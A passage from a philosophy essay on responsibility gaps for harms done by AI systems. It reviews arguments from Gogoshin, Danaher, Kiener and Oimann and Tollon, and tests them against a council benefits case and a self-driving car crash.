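Other writers ask what people want from holding someone responsible and whether they could get it another way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's worth. A programmer may be able to correct a hiring system that ignores women's applications even if nobody is a candidate for punishment. A funeral can honour a dead soldier even if nobody answers for the death. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Peter Königs adds that the law can impose sanctions for purely forward-looking reasons, and that such sanctions may satisfy the public's desire for justice.

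Gogoshin accepts that AI leaves responsibility gaps but doubts that blame does much good even when the wrongdoer is obvious. People who fear being blamed hide their mistakes or find a scapegoat. In the workplaces that Gogoshin cites, managers who stopped blaming individual workers found and addressed the deeper causes of problems. Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system agree to its use beforehand, knowing how often and how badly it fails, and then share responsibility as a group.

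These substitutes help future families more than the one already affected. A corrected database won't satisfy a mother who wants someone to admit having wronged her. If someone did wrong her, she can justly complain about a council that repairs the software without admitting it. But there is nothing to admit if nobody wronged her, even if an officer signed off on the decision.

John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. In 2016 he worried about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did and can't find a suitable target. But in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that moral choices are often tragic, because no option does justice to all the competing considerations. People can deceive themselves about this, bear the burden of choosing, or pass that burden to someone else. Handing the choice to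 a machine could spare everyone the burden, but only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for the result.

Suppose the council has one emergency payment left and two families about to be evicted. Letting software choose might spare an officer years of regret, and asking her to approve its choice would give the burden back to her. The mother's case involved no such conflict, because she was entitled to the money and nobody had a good reason to take it from her. Even in the emergency case, leaving the choice to a machine may draw attention away from the people who decided to fund one payment instead of two.

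### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He relies on strict answerability:

1. A person must answer for a harm if she caused it or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.
2. When an AI system does harm, many people have usually contributed to it, including engineers, testers, regulators, screen designers and users.
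3. These people had obligations to guard against that kind of harm. Some obligations were common to all of them, and others came with their particular jobs.
4. So many people must answer for the harm.

The first premise is the most controversial because it doesn't require fault. Kiener defends it with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Like Wolf's careless driver, he can't decently say that the death had nothing to do with him. To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who promised the children a day at the beach and couldn't manage it should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver was supposed to avoid hitting anyone. He took every precaution and hit a child anyway, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. Kiener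 offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

Kiener denies that the second premise makes each person's responsibility too small to matter. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he argues that responsibility is not divided among the people who share it, so fifty people who contributed to a crash would not each bear only a fiftieth of the responsibility. The two huntsmen who shot the same person at the same time are each fully responsible, because the presence of another killer is no excuse.

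The case is harder if neither shot would have killed the victim alone. Sara Bernstein argues that each person's responsibility is then proportionate to their causal contribution. Kiener accepts that contributions can affect the degree of responsibility, but he thinks Bernstein confuses partly causing an outcome with causing part of it. Each huntsman helped to cause the whole death, which cannot be divided into halves for each to be responsible for.

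In Kiener's version with a self-driving car, an engineer called Carol has designed software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in a gap in the fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it. Kiener thinks a person either is answerable or isn't, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and victims may have reason to ask that person first.

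In the benefits case, the clerk who mixed up the files, the manager who set the pace and the officer all contributed and had a duty to guard against wrong stops. The stranger whose wages ended up in the file had no such duty. Kiener would also exclude the colleague who would have approved the stop if the officer had refused, because a backup who never acted didn't cause anything.

Critics can say that this still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. Once people have a fair and workable way of making each other answer, he sees no further need for blame unless their inquiries reveal a fault. This reply is reasonable in the mother's case but less convincing for Sparrow's surrendering soldiers. Their families would want a court to condemn the killing, and an explanation from fifty well-meaning engineers falls well short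 of that, although the families' wish for a conviction doesn't make any of the engineers guilty.

Abundance creates a practical problem, because the mother can't question everybody and it would be unjust to pick one person arbitrarily. Kiener thinks it helps if someone volunteers, because others may then hold the volunteer answerable without having singled anyone out. This improves on his earlier account of taking responsibility. Critics had objected that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, and he can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable.

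A sign-off rule could do the same by giving the mother someone to approach first. That would be fair if the officer had freely agreed to this role and could find out what happened. If the council chose the officer only because her click came last, it has singled her out in the way Kiener calls unjust.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, also replaces the gap with two older problems, the problem of many hands and the question of whether groups can be responsible. The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* near Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, illustrates the problem of many hands. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. Königs likewise thinks the AI debate is really about the difficulty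 of determining how responsible a person is.

Oimann and Tollon object that this often misses the point, because Matthias claimed that nobody is responsible, and tracing every cause wouldn't find someone who is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes "epistemic responsibility gaps" from "control misalignments" to keep the two problems apart. An approval log is of limited help with epistemic gaps. It quickly identifies a person, but usually the one investigators could have found most easily without it.

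### Whether being responsible comes first

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because the participants disagree about what responsibility is and seldom say so. Some assume that a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as her control and knowledge, and that people may hold her responsible only if she is. Others assume that a person is responsible because people hold her responsible, through reactions such as resentment. Philosophers usually trace this second view to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, though he never put it in those terms.

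| | Believes in the gap | Denies the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Himmelreich, Steven Kraaijeveld, Danaher (in 2016) |
| Holding responsible comes first | Nobody they found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

The empty cell isn't surprising, since someone who thinks our practices determine who is responsible will probably treat an awkward new case as a reason to adjust the practices. But the table covers only seven writers, and Oimann and Tollon sorted them partly by their vocabulary. The sorting is also open to dispute. Gogoshin lists Himmelreich among those who accept gaps and find them harmless. Agreement on priority doesn't seem to settle the whole debate. Sparrow and Himmelreich both hold that being responsible comes first, but they disagree about whether controlling a risk is enough.

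Whether being responsible comes before being held responsible affects what a sign-off rule can do. If it does, the approval log is only a record of who is responsible, and it may be wrong. The council can make the officer responsible by giving her time, evidence and the power to refuse, but not by just adding her name to the log. If holding people responsible comes first, the rule might create the responsibility it assigns, since approvers might become responsible once families, managers and tribunals all treated them that way.

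This seems to allow people to make anyone responsible by agreeing to blame them, yet toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Those who explain being responsible in terms of holding responsible usually answer that the reaction must also be fitting. Someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake has an understandable fear, but the fear doesn't fit the wood. Resentment towards an officer who rang the employer and got a wrong answer seems misplaced in the same way. Both views can therefore agree that she isn't to blame.

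The two sides differ more over answerability. When a caterer ruins a wedding dinner, the hosts apologise to the guests because it is customary. A council could establish a similar custom for approvers, and the mother would get the same letter whichever side was right. Those who treat holding people responsible as more basic than being responsible could say that the custom itself made the officer responsible, while their opponents would say that her employer had given her a new duty.

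### What an approver can still add

Kiener finds many responsible people and Danaher would be glad to find none, but both arguments imply that the council doesn't need an approver in order to supply a responsible person. Either somebody else is already responsible or nobody needs to be. The officer may still catch errors, and she may be the easiest person for the family to question.

Those two jobs can conflict. Suppose an officer realises the next day that she approved a wrong stop. If the council uses the approval log to decide whom to discipline, she has a reason to keep quiet, which would leave the family without its money for longer.

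Her approvals may also obscure who was already responsible. A few senior people made the single decision to switch the system on, but a thousand approvals a day can make it look like many small decisions by junior staff. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and isn't inherent in the technology. If that is also true of councils, an inquiry should start with whoever made those choices.

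An approver also doesn't help much where everyone else was careful. If she was careful too, she doesn't deserve blame. A sign-off rule therefore gives the family someone to blame only when the approver approves something she should have refused.
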